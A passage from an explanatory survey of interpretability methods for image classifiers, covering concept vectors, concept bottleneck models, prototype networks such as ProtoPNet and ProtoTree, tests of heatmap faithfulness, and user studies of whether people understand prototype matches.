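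In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best detector has weights (1, −1). These weights are equally large, even though the signal reaches only the first sensor and its pattern is therefore (1, 0).

The weight on an irrelevant sensor can even be the larger one. In another example, the averages of two conditions differ only in the first entry, by 3, but the noise in the two entries is correlated. The best linear detector is then proportional to (1, 2), because the second entry helps cancel noise in the first. Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern recovered from a detector w is proportional to Σ_x w, where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of all the data. Here, this gives (1, 0) again.

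In the formula t(w_k − w_j)·a, a should be the pattern, because moving along a is meant to imitate adding the attribute. TCAV uses the weight vector of a linear classifier, which is a detector. Suppose stripes shift embeddings along (1, 1), and lighting shifts them by varying amounts along (0, 1). The second entry is then unreliable, so the best detector of stripes is (1, 0). If the weight difference is (2, −2), the formula correctly gives stripes no effect on woodpecker's lead when a is the pattern, but gives an increase of 2 per unit when a is the detector.

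Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, replace the detectors in TCAV with patterns. For an attribute that is either present or absent, the pattern is the difference between the mean embeddings of images with and without it. They compared both kinds of vector with the true direction, which they found by adding the attribute to an image and subtracting the original image's internal representation from that of the edited one. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network and on three datasets, patterns were closer to the true direction, while detectors were better at separating images with and without the attribute.

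The choice also mattered when Pahde and colleagues tried to remove an unwanted clue. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-photograph dataset, so that a network could learn to associate timestamps with cancer. They then trained the network further, penalising its sensitivity along the timestamp vector. In VGG-16, the share of the prediction that a heatmap method traced to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to between 54% and 60% with four kinds of detector. Accuracy on images without timestamps fell from 82% to 80%. In ResNet-18, the pattern lowered the share only from 30% to 28%, and accuracy fell from 84% to 76%.

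Using a pattern does not remove confounding. The difference (5, −3) between all striped and all plain birds is a pattern in this sense, but it still includes the difference between the species. We therefore need to use a pattern rather than a detector and to compare striped and plain birds within the same class.

### Classifiers that decide by attributes

In a *concept bottleneck model*, an encoder gives each attribute a score between 0 and 1, and a simple classifier predicts the class from these scores alone. If the classifier is linear, the contribution of an attribute such as "striped wing" to a class is its score times a weight. A user can also correct a wrong score and see whether the prediction changes.

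The explanation is only as good as the scores. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, compare three ways of training such a model:

- Independent training fits the classifier to the correct attribute labels. The attributes keep their meaning, but in use the classifier receives predicted scores, which contain errors it has never seen.
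- Sequential training fits the attribute scores first, freezes them, and fits the classifier to the predicted scores.
- Joint training fits both parts together. It is often the most accurate, but the scores can drift from their intended meaning and carry other information about the class, a problem known as leakage.

With leakage, the score for "striped wing" does affect the decision, but it may no longer measure stripes.

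Zhang and colleagues use sequential training and replace the usual linear classifier with a nearest-prototype rule. Each class has a prototype p, a vector of ones and zeros that marks which attributes the class should have. The distance from the vector of predicted scores u to a class is the sum of |u_i − p_i| over all attributes, and the model predicts the nearest class. The following example comes from their paper.

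| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class prototype | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted score | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | |
| Mismatch | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

This rule is also a linear head. Because every p_i is 0 or 1 and every u_i lies between them, the distance equals

Σ u_i − 2p·u + Σ p_i.

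The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest class is the one with the largest 2p·u − Σ p_i. The prototypes restrict the weights to 0 and 2 and fix the biases. Logistic regression, the usual linear classifier, could make every decision this method makes, although Zhang and colleagues present the method partly as a response to logistic regression's limited expressive power.

Even in this example, the distance to one prototype is not enough to explain the prediction. Attribute 7 contributes most to that distance, but it has no influence on which class is predicted. Because its score is 0.5, it adds 0.5 to the distance to every class, whether or not the class should have the attribute. Attribute 4 adds nothing to the distance to this prototype, but it adds 1 to the distance to any class that should lack it. To explain the choice between two classes, we have to compare their mismatches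 on the attributes where their prototypes differ.

The restricted weights cost little accuracy, as the table shows.

| Dataset | Attributes | Logistic regression | Attribute-list prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 312 | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Derm7pt (skin lesions) | 7 | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| RIVAL10 (objects and animals) | 18 | 99.2% | 99.0% |

The prototypes also held up better when Zhang and colleagues corrupted some of the scores, probably because no single attribute can have a very large weight. Distance can also be used to decide when to give no answer. With a threshold chosen so that about 95% of correct classes should fall within it, the method rejected 53% of the bird photographs, against 30% for a comparable rule based on logistic regression. Part of the difficulty is that the attribute scores, though 94.9% accurate on CUB-200, still include about 16 wrong attributes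 per photograph.

Networks for zero-shot learning also depend on attributes, because they must recognize classes for which they have no training photographs. For a new bird species, the network receives only a list of numbers that measure how strongly the species has each attribute. *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (Xu, Xian and colleagues, 2020) uses two sets of attribute vectors. One set, the prototypes, belongs to a module that takes the dot product of each prototype with every patch of the image and keeps the highest value as its estimate of the attribute. The network is trained to make these estimates match the attributes of the bird's species.

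A separate module chooses the class. It averages the patches into an embedding z and scores each class by

Σ_i φ_i (z·v_i),

where φ_i is the value of attribute i for that class and v_i is another learned vector for the same attribute. The attributes therefore do enter the decision, but through the vectors v_i. The prototypes influence the encoder during training and play no part in choosing the class. A heatmap showing where the "blue crown" prototype matches the photograph explains the estimate of that attribute, and only indirectly the choice of species.

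The results fit this division. On CUB-200, adding the prototype module and its training terms raised the share of body parts that the network located correctly from 30.7% to 52.8%, while accuracy on unseen species rose only from 70.0% to 72.0%. Most of the improvement in locating parts came from a training term that discourages prototypes for different body parts from relying on the same entries of the patch vectors. This term is meant to reduce confounding. Yellow crowns and yellow bellies often occur together, for example, so a network might use one to predict the other and then fail on a bird with a black crown and a yellow belly. The network still sometimes confused white bellies with white breasts.

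### Prototypes built from relevance

Most classifiers have no attribute layer. For these, *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) proposes PCX, which builds prototypes from each internal feature's contribution to a prediction instead of its raw value. The features are single neurons, and a person infers what each neuron means from the images in which it contributes most.

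For every training image of a class, PCX uses layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate how much each neuron contributed to the class's logit. It then fits one or more Gaussians to these contributions, and the mean of each Gaussian is a prototype of how the network usually recognizes the class. Subtracting a prototype from the contributions for a new image shows which features contributed more or less than usual. In one photograph of a flamingo, water contributed more than usual and the colour red less.

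Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the prototypes identify features that matter by removing the nearest prototype's most important features and measuring how far the logit fell. They also tested whether the prototypes could assign new images to the correct class among eight similar animal classes. The table compares relevance with average raw activation in three networks trained on ImageNet. Higher values are better.

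| Network | Effect of removing features: relevance | Effect of removing features: activation | Correct assignments: relevance | Correct assignments: activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 56.4% | 24.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 14.2 | 13.1 | 66.5% | 41.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 71.3% | 36.1% |

Relevance made a modest difference to the removal test, the one that bears on faithfulness. The larger gain in correct assignments may be partly because a feature's contribution to the leopard logit already depends on the leopard weights, so contributions to different classes differ even when the raw features are alike.

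PCX is most useful for finding predictions that a network makes for bad reasons. In the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic feature of the prototype was a Chinese watermark that covered many of the training images. The network also labelled a blurred image from another dataset as a Windsor tie. The image was close to the prototype of that class because blur contributed strongly to both, and many training photographs of ties have a low resolution.

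Comparing contributions reflects the decision more closely, because features that have no effect on the logit no longer count. But the distance between contributions is still not the logit gap. With the weight difference (2, −2), the earlier embeddings (1, 0) and (4, 3) contribute (2, 0) and (8, −6) to woodpecker's lead. These signed contributions add up to a lead of 2 in both photographs, but they are 8.5 apart because the distance also counts changes that cancel out in the sum.

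## What the encoder leaves unexplained

Networks such as KMEx and ProtoPNet use distances to prototypes to choose a class. But the encoder determines which patches or photographs end up close together, and the distance doesn't show why. If a network matches a gull's head with a prototype from another gull photograph, the two patches may share a white crown, a yellow beak, a blurred background or something that nobody would notice.

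Premise 5, that distance to prototypes measures the model's reasoning, therefore requires three things besides a head that uses distances. Changes that people can't see should have little effect on the distances. The highlighted region should be the one that the distance depends on. People who see a match should be able to tell what the network responded to. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on ProtoPNet and its successors.

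### Changes to the photograph

Someone who sees a bird's head next to a prototype of a head will assume that the network matched them because they look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) point out in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this assumption is correct only if the patches that look similar to people are also the ones the network scores as similar. They tested this on ProtoPNets trained on CUB-200.

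In their first experiment, they took correctly classified photographs and searched for pixel changes, too faint for people to notice, that would move a prototype's best match to a different part of the image. In one example, a prototype of a head matched the bird's stomach after the change, and the similarity was higher than it had been for the head before. The network still classified the species correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the changed match.

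Hoffmann and colleagues then tried this on 200 photographs, using the five most similar prototypes for each. They counted an attempt as successful if at least one of the five matches moved. They also tested a standard defence, adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it.

| Encoder | Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
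| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The defence prevented most of the attempts but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Limiting the encoder's Lipschitz constant would address the same weakness, but the encoders that Khan and colleagues trained for this purpose often exceeded their limit.

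One could object that nobody tampers with most photographs, and that ordinary classifiers are just as easy to mislead. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that the result is not very surprising and consider their second experiment more relevant in practice. In that experiment, they applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species and left the rest alone. JPEG, a common image format, saves space by discarding detail, which leaves faint traces in the picture. A real dataset could have the same flaw if its photographs of different species came from different sources.

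The table shows accuracy on test photographs with the same pattern of compression and on the original test photographs. The last two columns are for networks trained with a remedy that compresses each training photograph with 50% probability, whatever its species.

| Encoder | Same compression as in training | Original photographs | With remedy: compressed | With remedy: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
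| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

Without the remedy, accuracy fell by 31 to 36 points on the original photographs. Half the species had the same photographs in both tests, so the whole drop must come from the other half. If the two halves have about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on the affected species fell by 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species. This would also explain why they did better on the compressed test set than ProtoPNets trained on ordinary photographs, which reached 76% to 80%.

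Removing the compression lowered the similarity between the photographs and their best-matching prototypes, and often changed which prototypes matched best. But the explanation for a compressed photograph showed only part of a bird next to a similar part of another bird. The distances were faithful in the sense that the network used them to classify the photographs, but the explanation didn't show that they were small partly because of compression.

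The remedy reduced the accuracy gap to less than two points and made the similarities more stable, although they still varied somewhat with compression. However, it only works against a clue that someone already suspects. Hoffmann and colleagues mention lighting, cameras, zoom and motion as other possible sources of invisible clues. They don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general, and their experiments don't show how often networks rely on invisible clues in practice. They are most concerned about areas such as medical imaging, where a wrong explanation is harder to spot than it is for a picture of a bird.

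### Why a heatmap can highlight the wrong pixels

ProtoPNet also shows where in the photograph it found a match. It enlarges the 7 × 7 map of a prototype's similarities to the size of the photograph, interpolating between cells, and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. This assumes that each cell describes the part of the photograph at the same position.

A cell's *receptive field* is the set of pixels that can affect it. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so receptive fields grow with depth. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues calculated in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) that in most of the encoders used with ProtoPNet and its successors, every cell's receptive field is the entire photograph. In those encoders, a cell's position doesn't determine which pixels affected it.

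Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove in *Keep the Faith* that the heatmap can be completely wrong. Their example is a two-layer network and a 3 × 3-pixel image. The first layer copies every value one step down and one step to the right. The second layer does the same but keeps only every other position, which leaves a 2 × 2 grid. The value of the top-left pixel therefore moves to the centre and then to the bottom-right cell. Enlarging the grid produces a heatmap that highlights the bottom-right corner of the image, although the pixel in that corner has no effect on the grid.

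Wolf and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it satisfies a set of axioms, which is a narrower definition than Jacovi and Goldberg's. ProtoPNet's explanations break four of them:

- *Completeness* requires the pixels' contributions to add up to the difference in output between two inputs, such as the photograph and a blank image. The values in the heatmap do not add up to the distance, which comes from a single cell.
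- *Dummy* requires a pixel that never affects the output to have a contribution of zero. The example above breaks this axiom.
- *Sensitivity* requires a pixel to have a contribution other than zero if changing it changes the output. Cutting off all but the top 5% of the heatmap can remove such pixels.
- *Linearity* requires the contributions to a weighted sum of outputs to be the same weighted sum of the contributions to each output. ProtoPNet takes a logarithm between the distances and the class scores, so maps of the distances don't combine in this way.

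*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, satisfy all the axioms. The Shapley value of a pixel is the average change in the output when we add that pixel to an image in which some of the other pixels are set to a neutral value. Suppose an image has only two pixels, A and B. Its distance to a prototype is 10 if both are neutral, 6 with only A, 9 with only B, and 3 with both. Adding A changes the distance by −4 if B is neutral and by −6 if B is present, so A has a Shapley value of −5. For B, the changes are −1 and −3, so its value is −2. The two values add up to −7, the full change from 10 to 3.

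The number of pixel combinations doubles with each added pixel, so Wolf and colleagues approximate the Shapley values of a photograph. They also drop the logarithm, so each class score becomes a weighted sum of distances. Their method therefore explains a slightly modified ProtoPNet.

To compare the two kinds of map, Wolf and colleagues took the training photograph behind each prototype, where the distance to the prototype is zero. They removed pixels in each map's order of importance and measured how much the distance grew. The table gives their score for this increase, without its minus sign.

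| Dataset | Enlarged heatmap | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 0.0004 | 3.72 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.0018 | 1.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.0014 | 8.82 |

The test somewhat favours Shapley values, because they are also computed by replacing pixels and measuring the change in distance. But the heatmaps' scores are so close to zero that the highlighted pixels can hardly have mattered.

The Shapley maps are also harder to read. A ProtoPNet heatmap usually shows a compact spot, while the Shapley maps covered the head and body of most birds and much of the background. In a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays, they covered general anatomy such as the heart and spine. A prototype in these networks depended on most of the picture, so the compact spot seems to come from how ProtoPNet displays it. Wolf and colleagues leave open how to make explanations both faithful and easy to understand.

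### How far off the heatmaps are

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) report a less extreme result for ProtoPNet in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. They also tested ProtoTree, which arranges part prototypes in a decision tree. At each branching point, the photograph's similarity to one prototype determines which branch gets more weight.

They blackened up to 2% of the pixels, starting with those a map ranked highest, and measured how much of the original similarity remained on average. A lower share means the map's top-ranked pixels mattered more to the similarity. They tested enlarged heatmaps, random maps and *prototype relevance propagation* (PRP), which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to trace a similarity back through the encoder. The table gives the results for test photographs with a ResNet50 encoder.

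| Network and dataset | Enlarged heatmap | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

ProtoPNet's heatmaps were clearly better than random maps on cropped bird images, where the bird fills most of the picture. ProtoTree's heatmaps were barely better than random on either dataset.

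A misplaced heatmap can make a sound network look biased. In ProtoTree's enlarged heatmaps, 51.9% of the matched patches in test photographs seemed to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the patch overlapped the bird. With PRP, only 0.5% did. Someone using the enlarged heatmaps might reject the network because it seemed to compare branches, when the similarities actually depended on the bird. The compression experiment showed the opposite problem, where the explanation hid the network's reliance on a bad clue.

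Xu-Darme and colleagues also blackened pixels in the photographs the prototypes came from, in the order PRP ranked them. The similarity fell by 80% after they had blackened about 2% of the pixels for ProtoPNet with ResNet50 and about 7% for ProtoTree. So although every pixel can affect a cell, relatively few may have much effect. But blackened pixels are unlike anything in a normal photograph, so the black areas themselves may have caused some of the drop.

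Carmichael and colleagues instead designed a network, PixPNet, in which the location is certain. They calculate each cell's receptive field exactly from the encoder's structure and highlight the pixels inside it. To keep the receptive fields small, they use only the encoder's earlier layers. The table shows how accuracy on CUB-200 varied with average receptive field size.

| Encoder | Receptive field, as a share of the photograph | Accuracy |
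|---|---|---|
| VGG13, cut early | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG16, cut early | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG13, cut later | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG16, cut later | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG19, cut later | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt | 100% | 81.8% |

Restricting each match to about a tenth of the photograph lowered accuracy by 6.4 points compared with the best network, although part of this difference may be due to the encoders. PixPNet also drops the weights of ProtoPNet's last layer and adds up each class's ten similarities, so a less similar prototype can't contribute more to a class than a more similar one.

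Carmichael and colleagues tested their maps by starting from random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels in order of importance until the similarity returned to its original level. In the network with 9.7% receptive fields, this took 13% of the pixels with their map and 84% with an enlarged heatmap. In a ResNet50 with larger receptive fields, it took 73% with their map, 98% with an enlarged heatmap and 100% with PRP. PRP ranked best in Xu-Darme and colleagues' test, so the ranking of methods depends on the test and the network.

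A receptive field shows where in the image the network's information could have come from, but not what that information was. If a patch contains both a gull's head and compression artifacts, the network may have responded to either.

### Tracing a distance difference to the input

All these maps explain the distance to one prototype, but the choice between two classes depends on the difference between distances. In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) trace that difference back to the input. They study nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare an input with stored training examples, and support vector machines, which add up weighted similarities to selected examples.

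Their method relies on the fact that a distance difference is linear in the input. For an embedding z and two prototypes p_j and p_k,

‖z − p_k‖² − ‖z − p_j‖² = 2(p_j − p_k)·(z − ½(p_j + p_k)).

The right-hand side compares z with the midpoint between the prototypes. It is a dot product, which is a sum over entries, so it also shows how much each entry contributes to the lead of class j. For example, the photograph with embedding (4, 2) is closer to the gull prototype (4, 1) than to the sparrow prototype (2, 1).

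| Entry | Photograph | Gull | Sparrow | Part of the squared distance to gull | Contribution to gull's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 1 | 4 |

Gull's entire lead over sparrow comes from the first entry, but the second accounts for all of the distance to the gull prototype. Even a perfectly accurate map of that distance would therefore highlight the wrong entry for someone who wanted to know why the classifier didn't choose sparrow.

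A classifier with many stored examples has one such difference for every pair of examples from opposite classes. Bley and colleagues show that taking maxima and minima over these pairs reproduces the decisions of a nearest-neighbour classifier exactly, and that smoothed versions do the same for a support vector machine. They use layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the result among the input features. Their method can also measure contributions relative to a point between the midpoint and the origin, which they recommend for nearest-neighbour classifiers because it worked best in their tests. With such a point, the contributions generally no longer add up to the distance difference.

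To evaluate the explanations, Bley and colleagues removed features in order of importance and recorded when the predicted class changed. The score is 1 if the class never changes and approaches −1 if it changes almost immediately. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, their method beat an approximation of Shapley values and a method that removes one feature at a time on 9 of 11 datasets. On small chest X-ray images, their method scored 0.19, compared with 0.85 and 0.88 for the other two.

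These classifiers worked directly on tables of measurements or on pixels. If a classifier worked on the output of a deep encoder instead, the method would trace a decision only to the entries of the embedding, which have no obvious meaning. Relevance propagation could continue tracing it back through the encoder to the photograph, but Bley and colleagues did not test this combination.

### What people make of the matches

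Even if a map highlights the right pixels, people may not see what similarity the network detected in them. In *HIVE*, a framework for testing visual explanations on people, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. Four of the comparisons in these studies concern prototypes of birds. Participants did not see the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

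In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four different predictions and had to pick the correct prediction.

| Result | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants accepted | 73.2% | 66.0% | 50% |
| Incorrect predictions that participants accepted | 53.6% | 62.8% | 50% |
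| Correct choices among four predictions | 54.5% | 33.8% | 25% |

Participants accepted more than half of the incorrect predictions. With ProtoTree, they accepted incorrect predictions almost as often as correct ones. Yet across all the studies, they said they would prefer a network without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 points more accurate, depending on the risk involved.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no linear correlation with the network's similarity scores (0.06). One possible reason is that the scores varied too little. In an example that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce from the study, they range only from 0.960 to 0.993, and a correlation over such a narrow range can be low even if the scores broadly match people's ratings.

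The evidence for ProtoPNet is less clear. The rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 (p = 0.49) and −0.52 (p = 0.12), and neither was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues treat a negative correlation as a sign of agreement, presumably because rank 1 means the most similar, so −0.52 would indicate moderate agreement. These p-values are what we would expect from about ten data points, which are too few to rule out either moderate agreement or none.

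Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticize the design of *HIVE*. They argue that people interpret fine-grained rating scales differently, that rectangular patches include irrelevant parts of the picture, and that participants should see how strongly each prototype matched. They tested six part-prototype networks on images of birds, cars, and cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They asked simpler questions and replaced the rectangles with outlines that followed the heatmaps.

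Participants judged whether each prototype showed a relevant part of the object and whether the matched regions showed the same thing. They also tried to predict the network's decision from its ten most similar prototypes.

| Network | Acceptable prototypes | Matches that looked similar | Correctly predicted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
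| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |

Participants could predict 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions, although they found only 40% of its matches similar. This was possible because every prototype came with its class number and a relative similarity score, so a participant could pick the class that appeared most often near the top of the list without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool was harder to predict because its prototypes belong to several classes.

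Davoodi and colleagues also included only photographs that the network classified the same way with the ten prototypes alone as with the full set. For ProtoPool, this was true of just 12% of decisions. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, the network reached the same class only 39% of the time. This tests faithfulness because it compares the short explanation with the network's own output. It is easier to pass than the abductive test of Soria and colleagues, which requires the class to stay the same whatever values the unlisted prototypes take.

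The human judgments test understanding. An explanation that consisted only of the words "the network chose gull" would let everyone predict the decision but reveal nothing about how the network reached it. Participants may also see no resemblance between two patches even though the network used the distance between them.

The low ratings may also be partly due to the heatmaps. The outlines in Davoodi and colleagues' study followed each network's own heatmap. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that all but one of these networks either use enlarged maps or share ProtoPNet's code for producing them. They don't discuss the remaining network, SPARROW. If a heatmap highlights a branch when the similarity depended on the bird next to it, people will rightly say that the highlighted regions don't match. Repeating the study with more accurate maps would show how much of the gap comes from the encoder.

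Another reason is that only differences in distance matter, so a network can classify accurately without close matches. Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet with one prototype for each of seven groups of animals. It reached about 88% accuracy, although the prototypes bore little resemblance to the regions they matched.

### Stating what makes two patches similar

When the pictures don't show why two patches match, the explanation can add the reason in words. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change one visual property of a photograph at a time and measure the effect on ProtoPNet's similarity score. They shift the hue, reduce the saturation or contrast, warp the shapes or smooth out the texture. The importance of a property for a match is

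similarity of the original photograph − similarity of the altered photograph,

with both similarities taken at the same patch. To describe a prototype in general, they average this difference over all training photographs and give more weight to those that match the prototype well. Otherwise, photographs without the relevant part would pull every average towards zero. They also adjust the strength of the changes so that each one moves the encoder's output by the same distance on average.

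The results can contradict what a prototype seems to show. For a prototype showing a waterbird's webbed feet, hue was much more important than shape, although we would expect shape to matter. Its best matches from other species were birds with red feet. For another prototype, showing a red eye, the color red was not very important. Its best matches included birds with black eyes surrounded by light and dark stripes.

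This method is relevant to faithfulness as well as understanding because it tests what the similarity depends on without asking for anyone's opinion. However, it covers only the properties that someone chooses to alter. The five tested did not include JPEG compression, although it would be easy to add. Changing one property can also change another, as when smoothing a bird's texture blurs its outline. With 2,000 prototypes and five properties, each photograph has 10,000 importance scores, so a user still needs to know which matches affected the decision.

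Nauta and colleagues also report that a prototype's general scores are about the same on training and test photographs. But the test they cite compares averages, and the very small p-values they give would normally mean that the averages differ. The examples are therefore better evidence for the method than this test.

In their survey of 53 papers published between 2019 and 2025, Elhadri and colleagues still list the difference between human and network similarity as an open problem. They describe a newer network, LucidPPN, that shows the role of colour in a match but not the role of shape or texture.

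*Tell me why* (2025), a user study, tested whether a prototype has one consistent meaning. It randomly selected 50 images in which a prototype contributed to the prediction and checked how many showed the same thing. For one prototype, all of them showed a bird's breast, and for another, 82% showed a human. A third responded to text in the pictures, such as a photographer's signature, which could be an unwanted clue. Looking at many matches can reveal a pattern that a single pair of patches would not, but people still have to guess which shared property the network uses.

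EPIC changes an encoder's coordinates to obtain purer prototypes. In a user study of the method, Borycki and colleagues found that participants tended to trust correct predictions but had difficulty identifying incorrect ones, much as in *HIVE*. *ProDG* (2026), which generates pictures of prototypes instead of taking them from training data, asked participants which of two explanations better suited a photograph. One explanation used the classes that the network had activated most strongly, and the other used random classes. Participants could often choose correctly just by matching a picture of a gull to a photograph of a gull, so their success is little evidence of the network's reasons.

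The most encouraging result comes from *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied a program that had learned to drive a simulated racing car by trial and error. Each prototype was a typical situation for an action such as accelerating. Two groups of 25 people tried to predict what the program would do in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The prototypes helped people anticipate its failures but did not make them more confident overall. This is more useful than greater trust in every prediction, although the study was small and driving actions are easier to recognize than differences between bird species.

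A similar experiment could test whether people understand what an image encoder responds to. Participants would see a match between two pairs of red, webbed feet and predict whether changing their colour or their shape would lower the similarity score more. The researchers would then make each change and compare the predictions with the network's scores. Participants could not succeed by counting class numbers, as they could when predicting ProtoPNet's decisions.
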